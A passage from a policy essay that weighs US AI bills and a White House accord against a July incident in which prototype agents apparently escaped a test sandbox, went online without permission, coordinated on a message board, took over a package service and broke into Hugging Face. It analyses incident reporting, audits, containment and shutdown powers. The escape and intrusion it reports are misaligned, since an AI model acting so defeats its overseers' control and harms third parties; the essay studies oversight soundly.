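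The companies also pledged that their models won't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. That describes the July break-in fairly well, and the pledge would have covered the prototype. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standard for what an auditor must test. Companies also don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

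On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to adopt minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against.

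An auditor at OpenAI in June might have asked why the company monitored its coding agents' reasoning but not the reasoning of agents in hacking tests. OpenAI could have ignored the question without legal consequences. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that competition makes this likely because of a collective action problem: a company that puts safety first risks falling behind the others.

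### A new Congress and a possible veto

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

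A veto by Trump is a real possibility. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them. The current texts are therefore best read as opening positions.

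### The main proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills as the most ambitious. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, now revised by Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, relies more on outside review of each company's own safety plan. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

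Trahan wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has not formally joined the new version. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), their July bill was one of 11 that they split from a 269-page draft. That bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision would allow stricter state laws, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. The details below come from the July text.

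Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Anthropic has circulated its own draft proposal. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test models before they go on sale.

| Proposal | What triggers the main duty | What the checker examines | Who checks | Sanction |
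|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Training and release | The company's controls on its models | An internal team, an outside auditor and the board | None |
| MONITOR Act | Release | The model | Independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release | The model, against government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | A block on release, and liability to third parties |
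| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | The company's safety plan and governance | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Offering an expensive, high-earning system to others | The ability to shut the system down | Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
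| Risk Evaluation Act | Release of a model trained above 10^26 operations | The model, its code and its training data | Energy Department | Daily fines |
| Anthropic's draft | Training very large models at a large company | The company and its models | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A judge can halt a model in extreme cases |

### Reviews before release

MONITOR's licence, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype and so would never have needed to apply. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the same limit. Its tests would look for the right things, including loss of control and "scheming behavior" (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), but they would take place when a model was about to reach the market. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame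 and colleagues, 2026) reports that a July bill by Senator Mark Warner also concentrates on testing before deployment and that its incident reporting would be voluntary.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already a commercial product, so a licence would have covered it. But the licensing review would presumably have examined the version customers use, with its safeguards on, whereas OpenAI had reduced those safeguards for the hacking tests.

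These bills are better suited to AI-specific failures that reach the public, such as a commercial agent breaking into a stranger's account while booking a holiday. A review might catch that behavior before millions of people were using the agent.

SAFE would go further by also requiring tests before internal deployment. A coalition of consumer and AI safety groups had asked the Senate for this in September, in a joint letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). A few OpenAI staff used the prototype, which probably counts as internal deployment, so SAFE's evaluators could have examined it. They would have arrived after the training in which the model learned to probe its surroundings, and today's alignment tests would probably have missed that behavior. Even so, they would have been the first people outside OpenAI to examine the model.

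All such reviews involve testing what a model can do to find out whether it is safe to deploy, and the July agents escaped during a test of this kind. A statute that required more tests of dangerous capabilities without specifying how to contain the models being tested might cause more escapes.

### Reports to the government within days

California requires AI developers to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights only if someone dies or is hurt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

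The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. A separate bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would allow seven days. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that his bill covers models that attempt to evade human oversight. If both bills had been in force this summer, and OpenAI's staff had recognised each event as reportable, the deadlines would have been as follows.

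| What someone at OpenAI knew | FRONTIER deadline | Moran deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents were going online without permission | 29 May | 2 June |
| 27 June: agents were moving into other parts of the network | 30 June | 4 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken over the package service | 8 July | 12 July |
| 20 July: agents had attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 27 July |

Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so three of FRONTIER's deadlines and two of Moran's fell before the break-in.

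OpenAI might have disputed that the earlier incidents counted as "loss of control". FRONTIER's list of definitions doesn't include the term, and a company could say that a few agents with unexpected web access don't amount to it. That argument would have been much harder to make after the takeover on 5 July. Moran's bill applies only to models that the Commerce Department has designated as capable enough to be dangerous, and the department might not know that an internal prototype exists.

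FRONTIER's penalties are also heavier than California's because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If OpenAI had been required to file a report by 29 May and still hadn't when it went public on 21 July, the report would have been 53 days late and the company could have faced up to $53 million in penalties. California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

A report would not by itself have stopped anything, because both bills send it to the Commerce Department, not to the organisation whose computers the agents have entered. But to write it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to gather the facts and get them approved, probably by senior people. The leaders who handled the takeover in July didn't know about the agents' message board. A report at the end of May would have made it much harder for them not to know. I expect that keeping leaders informed would be FRONTIER's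 most useful effect in a case like this one.

### Checks inside the company

FRONTIER proposes that an auditor check each year whether a large developer has complied with its published safety framework. At the very largest companies, which surely include OpenAI, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework, the company's governance and its monitoring are adequate. The verifier's assessment would cover the company's internal use of AI, and the verifier could request access to records, staff and systems.

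This would address organisational failures more directly than any licence. In June a verifier could have asked who had the authority to stop a test. But a verifier must report only at least every six months, and the break-in came 46 days after the first warning in May, so a six-monthly report would have had roughly a one in four chance of falling due in between.

The standard for "adequate" is weaker than it sounds. Under the July text, a company has done enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk:

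B > p × L

where B is the anticipated benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a model promises $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, an expected loss of $50 million. It passes easily. Suppose also that a $1 million improvement to its sandbox would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent and so avoid $45 million of expected loss. Negligence law, which weighs each precaution separately, would require the improvement. FRONTIER's test doesn't, because the model passes without it.

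Like California's law, the test excludes harm short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The new regulator could partly correct this by including containment in the minimum requirements it would set for frameworks and assessments. The nine topics that a framework must cover include protecting model weights from theft but don't mention sandboxes.

SAFE would give the company less discretion. The company's models would have to meet government standards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could use that power to require a person to monitor every high-risk test. Evaluators who worked in OpenAI's offices in May might also have heard about the message board from the team that found it.

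Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE's timetable its biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. FRONTIER would hardly be faster, because the regulator would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework that explicitly covers the July failure. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the framework's federal standards would address "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments". The proposal isn't yet a bill, and its audits would take place before release, so the drafters would still have to extend them to models that are never released.

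### Shutdown orders

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. That ability would have helped OpenAI in July, when the company took nine days to find and shut down every version of the prototype. But the bill would not have applied. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

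The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model launched this year would therefore be exempt, however dangerous, unless the bill counts a whole product line as one system.

FRONTIER's emergency power does cover models inside a company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. On 8 July, the agents were known only to have attacked OpenAI's own network, so it would have been hard to show that billion-dollar damage was imminent. By 20 July the evidence was stronger, but OpenAI was already stopping the tests.

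Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold but would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court in Washington to halt the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use. Anthropic has a reason to want this, since the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents the leading developers have disclosed has come near the draft's thresholds.

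All these powers suit a disaster that someone foresees. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports FRONTIER but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. An order to cut the test environment's outgoing connections on 8 July would have delayed some of OpenAI's research and might well have prevented the attack. FRONTIER's July text appears to let the Secretary issue such an order only if a catastrophe is imminent.

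A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. The pause would have been the surest way to prevent the break-in, but it would also have stopped a lot of research that harmed nobody.

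### New rights to sue

SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Crowell & Moring also describe two narrower bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators: Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

These bills would have applied to the prototype, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the model is for sale. They could also help fill the gaps in existing law on unintended intrusions and purely financial losses, though how much depends on their wording.

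Liability would have changed events in July only if OpenAI had feared it enough to take more care before the restart. But it covers both kinds of failure without requiring a standard for either. A company that expected to pay for its agents' break-ins could choose whether to spend money on the sandbox or on retraining the model.

### Should duties follow the company or the model?

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that duties should apply to the company, with spending on AI research as a possible trigger. Incidents since then support them on one point, because a rule about the prototype alone would have missed the package service, the on-call desk and the decision to restart, which were not properties of any model.

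FRONTIER combines the two approaches. A company comes under the law by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its size then determines its duties:

- Any such developer reports incidents and publishes information about the models it releases.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also needs a safety framework and a yearly audit.
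- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending needs a licensed verifier as well.

The word "and" exempts developers without revenue from the framework and audit requirements. A laboratory that raised $3 billion, spent all of it on research and sold nothing would have to report incidents but meet neither requirement, even though all its models would be internal-only. Anthropic's June framework avoids this. As Baker Botts describes it, the framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly research budget exceeded $1 billion. A spending trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would also cover the laboratory.

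However, company size is a poor guide to how strict containment should be, because the right level depends on the model. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply by starting from someone else's. A sensible statute would probably require containment plans based on a company's spending, and set the strength of containment based on tests of each model.

FRONTIER counts the computing used in later stages of training, which partly addresses the complaint that older thresholds missed reasoning models. But the regulator could raise, and not lower, its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

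### Objections to new rules

Critics worry first about cost and delay. A review before release delays one launch, but reviews before internal use could be needed much more often. If a developer started using a new internal version every 14 days and each review took 10 days, it would spend most of its time waiting. Congress could limit this by requiring a new review only when a model was clearly more capable than the last one reviewed. Containment standards would also slow research, but a developer could build a secure environment once and run many tests in it.

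Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could lead to nationalisation, and that fewer people will advance the technology if the government can take over their companies. That is a good argument against letting officials take over companies, but a much weaker one against an order that lapses after 45 days and that the developer can challenge at a hearing and in court.

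Rules can also entrench large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than their rivals. A supporter of FRONTIER quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office says that tying duties to development spending leaves smaller innovators free to build. This seems right for start-ups. A company that has just crossed the $1 billion line would feel the cost more than OpenAI does, but an audit would still be a small part of its budget. Trump has suggested almost the opposite, that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. The same rules seem unlikely to both bankrupt those firms and protect their position.

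The National Law Review warns that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. To avoid this, the FRONTIER bill would license competing verifiers and let them update their methods, and the regulator could revoke a licence if the methods became outdated. Fathom, which helped develop this approach, thinks it would keep pace with the science. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and a verifier that wanted more business might be lenient. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditor would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

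Regulators may lack the expertise to judge what companies tell them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. SAFE would give government evaluators direct experience of the models, but they would have to be recruited from the same small group of people that the developers want to hire. A lack of expertise is less of an obstacle for rules about company practice, because an ordinary network engineer could check compliance with many of them.

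If a failed test can lead to a lawsuit, developers may run fewer tests. The Kill Switch bill's exemption for structured testing would presumably prevent that, but it would also exempt the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked. A better exemption would cover whatever happens inside the test environment but would end when an agent affects someone else's computers. A developer that kept its model contained could then discover, without fear of liability, that the model lies, cheats or writes malicious code.

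Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, can't shut down copies that run on other people's machines. A duty to maintain a kill switch would therefore either be impossible for them to meet or amount to a ban on publishing. FRONTIER treats the release of weights as a change that may require a new risk assessment. Containment rules fit these developers better, because they test their models on their own computers before publishing them, as other developers do.
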